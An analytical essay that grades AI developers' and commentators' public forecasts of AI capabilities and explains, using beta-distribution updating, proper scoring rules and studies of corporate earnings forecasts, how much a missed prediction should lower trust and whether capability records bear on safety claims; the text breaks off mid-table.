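In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes this statement and his remark that such objectives were the "core thrust" of the company's research. On X, he called the intern an internal goal, said it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that power AI), and added, "We may totally fail at this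 goal".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its target of building an AI intern, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Six months earlier, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the target as an "autonomous" intern for tasks of about that length. The September definition kept the task length but did not include autonomy or the number of chips.

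According to OpenAI's own data, people had stepped in at least once over the preceding six months on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The company didn't say which measurement showed that its agents could handle tasks lasting a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, likewise noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics.

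OpenAI published more data in November in a second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

OpenAI may well have met the goal as it worded it in September, since human interns need supervision too. The word "autonomous" is much harder to reconcile with the November figures. Either way, this is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. The company was also working hard to make the forecast come true, so meeting it would be some evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan.

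### Musk and superhuman AI

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, rated this prediction "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, but noted that it is difficult to evaluate because AI's abilities are so uneven.

In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", by which he presumably meant everything. On that reading, the forecast expires on 31 December 2026 and has almost certainly failed, since OpenAI's agents still can't finish most half-day research tasks on their own.

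Musk's miss is also worse than Amodei's because he said "for sure." Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to what actually happens receives an infinite penalty. Nobody should take a casual remark that literally, but an observer can reasonably conclude that Musk's expressions of certainty carry little information about dates.

### Forecasts that are still open

Many of the most important forecasts have not come due. Taylor's list includes these from 2025:

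| Speaker | Forecast | Due | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | No test can run forever |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | People disagree about what AGI is |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI will "probably" arrive during the current US presidential term | January 2029 | The same, and "probably" covers anything above 50% |
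| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI that could, for example, discover relativity from what Einstein knew, "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028–2030 | Today's models have already read about relativity |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that Altman has called the term "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI would rather aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that means. This target is more concrete, but OpenAI would again write the definition.

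Legg usefully put a number on his forecast. But that forecast alone can't count much for or against his track record, because a 50% forecast gets the same logarithmic score, a one-bit penalty, whether or not the event happens.

Anthropic made its most ambitious forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt wrote that he knew of no other AI company with a similar official forecast. To make Anthropic's testable, he proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate any of three things: AI research, most scientific work that people can do remotely, or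 the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

Anthropic's language ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic gave its forecast a probability of about 50%. He gave it 6%. If the forecast came true, that would favour Anthropic over Greenblatt by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1, while a failure would favour Greenblatt by only 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. Anthropic took a risk by publishing a forecast that most people found implausible, and the company would deserve a good deal of credit if the forecast were right.

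Greenblatt also worked out that if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, AI should already succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks that take a person many months. METR measures this kind of progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Greenblatt had suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's internal engineering work, which gives less than two working days. Unreleased models may do better, but on this measure progress is well behind Anthropic's forecast.

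### Forecasts that were too cautious

Some forecasts from inside the companies came true early. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate, but if 50% is enough, his forecast probably came true about four months early.

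OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. By mid-August 2026, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. The forecast came true but was too cautious, and it gets little attention in arguments about hype.

### Why lists of predictions mislead

Collections of failed predictions are useful for finding examples, but they don't show how often a forecaster is right, because they leave out forecasts that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, including six by Musk and two each by Amodei, Altman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's six misses could have come from six forecasts or from sixty. People who make more forecasts will have more misses on such a list even if they are no worse at forecasting.

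Taylor includes correct predictions, but acknowledges a different selection effect, which is that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. She graded twelve forecasts about 2025 and marked only one as fully correct. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, had predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks on an agreed list. Only two of the twelve forecasts came from heads of AI companies, Musk and Amodei, so the list is better evidence about commentators than about developers.

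Retelling also distorts the record. Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but a caption in Fore's article said that it would. An observer who scores the caption will count a second miss, even though Amodei's wording allowed for the possibility that this would not happen. But a speaker who says "may" can also claim credit if the event happens and lose nothing if it does not. In January 2026 Amodei hedged again, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all software engineering from start to finish.

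### How outsiders have done

It is fairer to compare developers with other forecasters than with perfect foresight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an online survey that 421 people took around the end of 2024. Most had worked on or studied AI, typically for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

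| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
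| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group forecast benchmarks well and revenue poorly, although the starting figure for revenue was out of date. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which OpenAI did. A median forecast has an advantage over any one executive's forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. Still, the survey shows that specific, dated forecasts of AI progress were possible, and that enthusiasm about AI didn't always lead people to expect too much.

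In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, up from just under five at the time. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was 40. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

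The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, as she had expected, and the year isn't over. The figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in estimating how long people take to complete tasks could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Given that range, Cotra's first forecast looks reasonable and her second looks too high, so she may have reacted too strongly to one surprising result.

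Cotra had also chosen ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. On 13 August she scored them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Of the five likelier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It seemed on track to make a four-minute video. Fable's assessment was that AI had probably organised a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, but Cotra agreed with Sol's assessment that it probably had not.

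Of the five harder tasks, AI had not matched top players at a complex card game, made a festival-quality short film or written an excellent text adventure, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding. The fifth task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Cotra first thought AI had clearly done this, but changed her verdict to "beaten in spirit" after several people objected that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper.

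Overall, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Yet her probabilities may turn out to be well calibrated. They implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by the end of December, and by August there had been roughly three and one. Although she graded herself, her record is more useful than most developers' because she gave probabilities, published her errors and explained the doubtful cases.

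The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also publicly grades its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes most of the misses to errors of timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. Its hit rate is 48%, but it deliberately chooses unlikely events, and anyone could score higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Comparing this rate with a developer's would be meaningless unless their forecasts were equally difficult.

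Observers sometimes disagree about whether a forecast was too fast or too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's self-review of the scenario's first months, found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but that its valuation and the speed-up of AI research were behind. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, used METR's new estimates of research at Anthropic to conclude that the speed-up was now five months ahead of the scenario.

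Eleven days later, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Naam looked at the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's figures were more than 100 times too high. Both conclusions could be right, since agents that need frequent help can still speed up research a lot. But forecasters who can pick the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes their forecast look good.

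### Which developers have a record?

Too few of Google DeepMind's and Meta's forecasts can be scored to judge either company's accuracy. The forecasts by DeepMind's Hassabis and Legg are not due until 2028 or later. Zuckerberg predicted in January 2025 that an AI agent would match "a good mid-level engineer" that year, but he named no test. Taylor's list has no forecasts from the heads of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

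OpenAI has two forecasts that came true, but it graded one itself and set a low bar for the other. Anthropic has a clear miss by its chief executive, a probable hit by one of its researchers and an official forecast that is still open. These are too few forecasts to judge either company's general accuracy. Even a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would miss at least two of three forecasts about 16% of the time.

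Musk's record is the worst of these. His first forecast failed, his second is about to fail, and both erred in the same direction. That is enough reason to doubt his dates, but two remarks by one man are weak evidence of how well the rest of xAI can predict what its systems will do.

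## How much should a missed prediction lower trust in the next one?

A missed deadline should lower trust in some forecasters much more than in others, depending mostly on how confident they were and how long a record they already have. Observers can calculate the reduction by counting hits and misses or by scoring the probabilities a forecaster gave. If the errors follow a pattern, observers can also use the next forecast with a corrected date.

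### Counting hits and misses

Counting treats a forecaster as a source that is right with some fixed but unknown probability $x$. As in Olsson's model, the observer's trust is a probability distribution over the possible values of $x$. A beta distribution, written Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), is convenient because it is easy to update. Each hit adds one to $\alpha$, each miss adds one to $\beta$, and the expected reliability is always

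$$E[x] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used this distribution to turn feedback from online trading into reputation ratings.

Suppose an observer starts with Beta(2,1), which is what someone with no opinion would hold after seeing one correct forecast. The expected reliability is 2/3, the same mild trust that the simulated agents of Merdes and colleagues started with. If the forecaster then gets two forecasts right and four wrong, the observer's belief becomes Beta(4,5), and expected reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

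That figure is very uncertain. After the six results, there is a 95% probability that the forecaster's true reliability is between 0.16 and 0.76, and a 36% chance that it is above one half. Before those results, the 95% range was 0.16 to 0.99. The results make it unlikely that the forecaster is excellent, but they barely change the lower end of the range.

Under this formula, a miss multiplies expected reliability by $n/(n+1)$, where $n = \alpha + \beta$ is the weight of evidence the observer already has. With $n = 3$, the first miss cuts expected reliability from 0.67 to 0.50. With $n = 30$ and the same starting value, one miss would cut it only to 0.65.

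Even a long record leaves a lot of doubt about a forecaster's reliability. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, far more than anyone can grade for Anthropic or OpenAI. An observer who starts from a Beta(2,1) prior and counts the report's 13 partial hits as misses would estimate its reliability at 0.49, with a 95% range from about 0.37 to 0.60. Giving partial hits half credit, as the report does in an alternative score, raises its hit rate from 48% to 57%, so the choice of grading rule can matter almost as much as the uncertainty left by 69 forecasts.

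The main weakness of counting hits and misses is that it ignores how difficult the forecasts were. Suppose a forecaster predicts events of a kind that happen only 10% of the time, and 44% of the predicted events happen. Each prediction raises the odds of the event from 1:9 to about 4:5, a likelihood ratio of about 7. The forecaster is wrong more often than right, but the predictions are still very informative. Putting a hit rate of 0.44 into Olsson's formula would therefore be a mistake, because the formula treats a report from any source with average trust below 0.5 as evidence against the claim.

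### Scoring the probabilities

Counting also ignores how confident the forecaster was, which scoring rules take into account. Let $q$ be the probability the forecaster gave, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the two standard formulas for yes-or-no events, in both of which a lower score is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = (y - q)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -y \log_2 q - (1-y)\log_2(1-q)$$

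The logarithmic score is in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Both rules are "proper", which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score this is easy to check. If the forecaster believes $p$ and says $q$, the expected score is

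$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. A rule that used the plain distance between $q$ and $y$ would not have this property. Someone who believed 65% would get the best expected score by saying 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

The two scores differ most in how they treat overconfidence:

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
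|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.64 |

When a prediction misses, having stated it with 99% confidence instead of 90% raises the Brier score by about a fifth but doubles the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is more useful for deciding whom to trust, because a one-bit difference between two forecasters' scores means that the better forecaster gave twice as much probability to what happened, a likelihood ratio of 2.

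For example, a forecaster who gave 65% to an event that didn't happen loses one bit to a rival who gave it 30%, as in the comparison between Amodei and a sceptic. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the rival by 2 to 1. If the two then give the same probabilities for a similar event, the observer's own probability will be about 42%, roughly six percentage points lower than the 47.5% it would have been before the miss.

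If the event had happened, the forecaster would have beaten the rival by 1.12 bits. If one of the two is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as that person's probabilities imply, that person gains about 0.37 bits per forecast on average. The evidence would then take about 18 forecasts like this one to reach 100 to 1.

Few people in AI make numerical forecasts that anyone can score. One exception in *2025 in AI predictions* is Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36 and a logarithmic score of 1.32 bits.

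When the speaker gives no number, the observer has to supply one, as Greenblatt did in reading Amodei's coding forecast as 65%. The penalty for a miss depends heavily on that number. If the observer reads a failed forecast as 50%, a rival who said 30% outscores the speaker by about half a bit, but the gap grows to 2.8 bits if the observer reads it as 90%.

For a fair comparison, both forecasters must also have answered the same questions. Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules* compares forecasters by their average scores on a shared set of events.

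### Correcting the date

When forecasts come true late, an observer can divide the time each event took by the time the forecaster predicted. If the ratio is steady, the observer can multiply the next forecast by it. For someone whose projects always take twice as long as predicted, a forecast of 18 months effectively means 36. Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected Amodei's "three to six months" to become nine to fifteen, which is two to three times the midpoint of the original forecast.

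The AI Futures Project has used a version of this method on its own scenario, AI 2027. It compares each indicator with the scenario, estimates the relative pace of real progress, and rescales the remaining dates. In February 2026 it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved this period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

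### Steady errors and erratic ones

Adjusting a forecaster's predicted dates for past errors works only if those errors are consistent. Suppose one forecaster's last three projects took 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 times as long as predicted, while another's took 0.5, 1.0 and 4.5 times as long. Both sets of ratios average 2. If each now predicts 12 months for a new project, the first forecaster's will probably take about two years, but the second's could take anything from six months to four and a half years.

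Statisticians express this by splitting a forecaster's average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{(standard deviation of the errors)}^2$$

Bias is the average error, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. An observer who knows the bias can remove it by adjusting each forecast by that amount. The standard deviation measures how much the errors vary, and this adjustment doesn't remove that variation.

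Some of the best evidence on how people treat biased forecasters comes from company earnings forecasts. Executives often forecast their company's earnings per share, the company later reports the real figure, and the change in share price after the forecast shows how strongly investors reacted to it.

*Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) compares two managers who forecast earnings. Manager A's forecasts are always three cents too low. Manager B's are one cent too low half the time and one cent too high the other half. B is more accurate, but A is more useful, because anyone who knows A's habit can add three cents and get the exact figure. If investors expect 50 cents and A forecasts 48, they should raise their estimate to 51. If B forecasts 48, the true figure could equally be 47 or 49.

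The researchers tested this on 6,813 quarterly forecasts by chief executives from 2002 to 2010. They classed an executive as consistent if the executive's errors over the previous two years had varied less than those of outside analysts, and as accurate if the executive's forecasts had been closer than the analysts' more than half the time. Consistent executives made 85% of the forecasts, and accurate ones made 49%.

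After adjusting for predictable bias, Hilary and colleagues measured how far share prices moved over three days for a given amount of news in the forecast. Consistency had roughly two to five times the effect of accuracy. Once they controlled for consistency, the effect of accuracy was usually no longer statistically significant, and analysts' revisions of their own forecasts showed much the same pattern.

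At companies with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, share prices responded to the consistency of forecasts but not to their accuracy. At companies with few of them, where the readers of forecasts were less experienced, prices responded to accuracy but not to consistency. Consistency also mattered more when the bias was large, which makes sense because people are more likely to notice a large bias and correct for it.

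Investors may react to things that don't predict earnings. But the researchers also found that consistent executives' errors were easier to predict, falling 25% closer to the bias predicted by a statistical model. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) examined how this bias varies with managers' incentives. A correction that works under one set of incentives may fail under another.

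### When the discount is too large

Investors can also take a poor record too seriously. Ng, Tuna and Verdi describe a way to detect this in *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (2013). Suppose investors expect earnings of 5 cents a share and a manager correctly forecasts 10. If they doubt the manager and raise their estimate only to 7, the price will rise further when the company reports 10. If prices keep moving in the direction of the forecast for months afterwards, investors discounted the forecast too much.

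Ng and colleagues looked at whether share prices kept drifting after 23,822 managers' forecasts from 1996 to 2008. Investors at first reacted more strongly to managers with accurate records. In the three days around a forecast, the gap in returns between the shares with the best and worst news was about three percentage points wider for managers with the best records than for those with the worst. Over the next three months, the shares with the best news beat those with the worst by a further 4.60% if the managers had poor records, but by only 1.59% if they had good ones.

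Managers with more accurate past forecasts also made more accurate current ones, so investors were right to distinguish between managers, but they did so too strongly. For annual forecasts, though, the difference between managers with good and bad records was too small to rule out chance. This matters for AI because many of the important forecasts look years ahead. The study also measured accuracy, not consistency, so a manager whose forecasts were always three cents too low counted as less credible. Investors who ignored such a manager were missing useful information, which may explain part of the drift.

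### Applying this to AI developers

Earnings forecasts are close to an ideal case for assessing a forecaster's track record. To judge consistency, Hilary and colleagues required at least six quarters of forecasts by the same chief executive over two years, all of the same quantity. AI developers make fewer forecasts, and hardly any two concern the same thing.

With one or two completed forecasts, an observer can't tell whether a forecaster habitually predicts events too early or just made one bad guess. Completed forecasts are also a biased sample because they exclude predicted events that are overdue and still haven't happened. For those, the observer knows only the minimum delay, so a ratio based on completed forecasts understates how late the forecaster's predictions tend to come true. Correcting the predicted date also doesn't help if the event never happens.

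With so few forecasts, each doubtful grade matters a lot. With a Beta(2,1) prior, one hit raises expected reliability to 0.75 and one miss lowers it to 0.50. The grade for Amodei's coding forecast may depend on whether single-use scripts count as code.

Graders with plenty of numbers face the same problem. The AI Futures Project got its 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred 65% because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result.

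AI 2027 made errors in both directions. It predicted that the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, so slowing down every forecast by the same factor would have made the revenue forecast worse.

The hardest problem is that the speed of AI progress changes. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027 in *Q2.5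 2026 Timelines Update*, though they had dropped some old predictions from the comparison. AI's speed-up of software research was much further behind schedule than their other measures.

By November the result for AI-driven research had reversed. Lifland and colleagues reported that month that it was five months ahead of the scenario, based on an estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Anyone who had used the August factor to push back the scenario's dates would have moved this forecast in the wrong direction.

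Lifland's personal forecasts show the same danger. The group's original model gave a median date of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate. By November, Lifland and all the co-authors expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That forecast may also be wrong, but a correction that seemed sensible in August was out of date within three months.

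Correcting forecast dates is safest over short periods and for one measure at a time. When a developer has only two or three completed forecasts, scoring them is a more defensible way to decide how much to lower trust, because scores account for how confident the developer was.

### Would leaders stop making forecasts?

If leaders lose trust for missed predictions but not for vague remarks, they may decide to be vague. Greenblatt worried that his criticism of Amodei's forecast would add to this incentive. To offset it, he promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions.

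The worry is reasonable if observers give silent companies too much credit. Under Beta(2,1), a company that never makes a checkable forecast keeps an expected reliability of 0.67, while one with two hits and four misses falls to 0.44. But observers don't have to start so high. If a forecaster is right with probability $p$ and the observer's current average trust is $m$, one more checkable forecast changes that trust on average by

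$$\frac{p - m}{n + 1}$$

Forecasting therefore builds trust, on average, whenever $p$ is greater than $m$. If observers started at 0.4 for companies with no record, any company that expected to be right half the time would gain by making forecasts.

Observers also have good reason to start with less trust in a company whose predictions are habitually vague. Its leaders know more than outsiders about how well they can forecast, and leaders who expect to miss have the most to gain from vagueness. Habitual vagueness is therefore some evidence of poor forecasting, though weak, because a company may also withhold details to protect its plans or on legal advice.

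Scoring reduces the problem further. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% will score a bit worse than a rival who says 30% on some questions, but better over many. Someone who says only that an event "may" happen avoids the loss, but gives listeners little reason to change their minds, because the statement fits almost any outcome. Leaders who want governments or investors to act on a forecast therefore have a reason to be more specific.

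Companies seem willing to accept some punishment for missed earnings forecasts. Investors give less weight to forecasts from managers with poor records, yet the database that Hilary and colleagues used contained 37,286 earnings forecasts for the quarters from 2002 to 2010. Ng and colleagues cite a survey in which executives said they issue voluntary disclosures such as forecasts to build a reputation for accurate and transparent reporting. Specific forecasts also help investors. *Do management EPS forecasts allow returns to reflect future earnings?* examined 18,253 company-years from 1998 to 2003 and found that share prices reflected future earnings better when companies made more frequent or more precise forecasts.

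The comparison is limited because managers who stopped forecasting after a bad miss drop out of these samples, and because an AI executive may get more attention for a bold forecast than blame when it fails.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, advises managers to earn credibility by reconciling their forecasts with the audited results. AI companies could likewise grade their own forecasts in public, as the State of AI Report does. Its 2026 edition added nine forecasts for 2027. Greenblatt would like Anthropic to make forecasts for the next three to twelve months, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do on its own and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Some of these forecasts would miss, but with a dozen a year, observers could soon tell whether the errors are consistent enough to correct for.

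## Does a record on capabilities carry over to claims about safety?

The statements by AI developers that outsiders can score are mostly about what AI will be able to do, while the claims that matter most to a regulator or a customer are about whether it is dangerous. How far a bad record on capabilities should lower trust in safety claims depends on what caused the errors. A company that missed a date because the future is hard to predict may still run excellent safety tests. But if it missed because it was exaggerating, it might exaggerate about safety too.

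### What a track record can establish

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records, and thinks track records may be the best evidence.

Goldman argues that laypeople can grade some of an expert's past answers even in a field they don't understand, because a statement only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to assess later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it is happening. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have information or methods that other people lack.

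Goldman claims only that this verifies expertise within the same domain. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions about it. A good record of forecasting capabilities is therefore evidence of expertise in safety only to the extent that both kinds of question can be answered with the same knowledge and methods.

Safety assurances are also a poor basis for a separate track record. Goldman notes that a right answer is most impressive when there were many possible answers, as when engineers had to choose a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. "This system is safe" has only one alternative, so a company could often be right by luck. Some assurances may never become easy to check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed old long-range forecasts, found that even a precise forecast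 can be hard to grade if the necessary information is private or untrustworthy.

Even fully accurate track records can mislead people who rely on them too heavily. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who each toss a coin repeatedly to estimate its bias and can see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. When the scientists also took account of the opinions of colleagues with the best records, they ended up less accurate, and worse at recognising the real experts among them, than when they used only their own tosses. This happened because they settled too early on the opinions of a few colleagues. Officials and journalists who all defer to the developer with the best early forecasts could make the same mistake.

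Huang mentions in a footnote that people sometimes apply a track record in one subject to a related one, such as when they treat a company's success with electric cars as evidence that it could develop electric helicopters. That seems reasonable, since both use batteries and motors. It is less clear what forecasting AI progress has in common with testing an AI system for danger.

### Is good judgement one skill or many?

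There is a simple argument that people who are right about one subject are more likely to be right about many others. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half jokingly, that someone who wants good economic advice should look for economists who believed, when the view was still unpopular, that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. Those economists identified a true idea among many confusing claims about archaeology, so they may be able to do the same in economics.

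Research on forecasting gives some support to the idea that a record on capabilities carries over to claims about safety. Much of it concerns superforecasters, the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting competition that the US intelligence agencies' research arm launched in 2011. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about many kinds of events (a correlation of about 0.87). Sensitivity to base rates and skill in Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The test isn't perfect at identifying individuals, since a third of superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile.

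The skill also seems to extend a little beyond forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that tested whether they followed the rules of logic and probability, treated similar cases alike, and told different cases apart. The superforecasters did as well as or better than both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The researchers concluded that good judgement may be more of a single skill than people had thought.

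Knowledge of the subject matters too. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's finding that its best forecasters scored higher on both intelligence and political knowledge than the rest of an already able group. But expertise often adds less than experts expect. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led much of this research, says in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that well-informed amateurs are "not appreciably less accurate" than people immersed in a subject. The evidence that skilled generalists beat specialists is thin. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

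Specialists can forecast better than generalists on some questions in a field but not on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Single events could also have changed the result for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

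Some forecasting skill is general, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from comparing one set of probability judgements with another. Finding a hidden flaw in an AI system is a different kind of work, and a superforecaster might be bad at it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest study to compare people's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run danger. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk. They gave probabilities on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive the century. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

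Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the first results in 2023. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the details of each subject. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had persuaded the other much.

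By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the four results on AI progress surprised both groups:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
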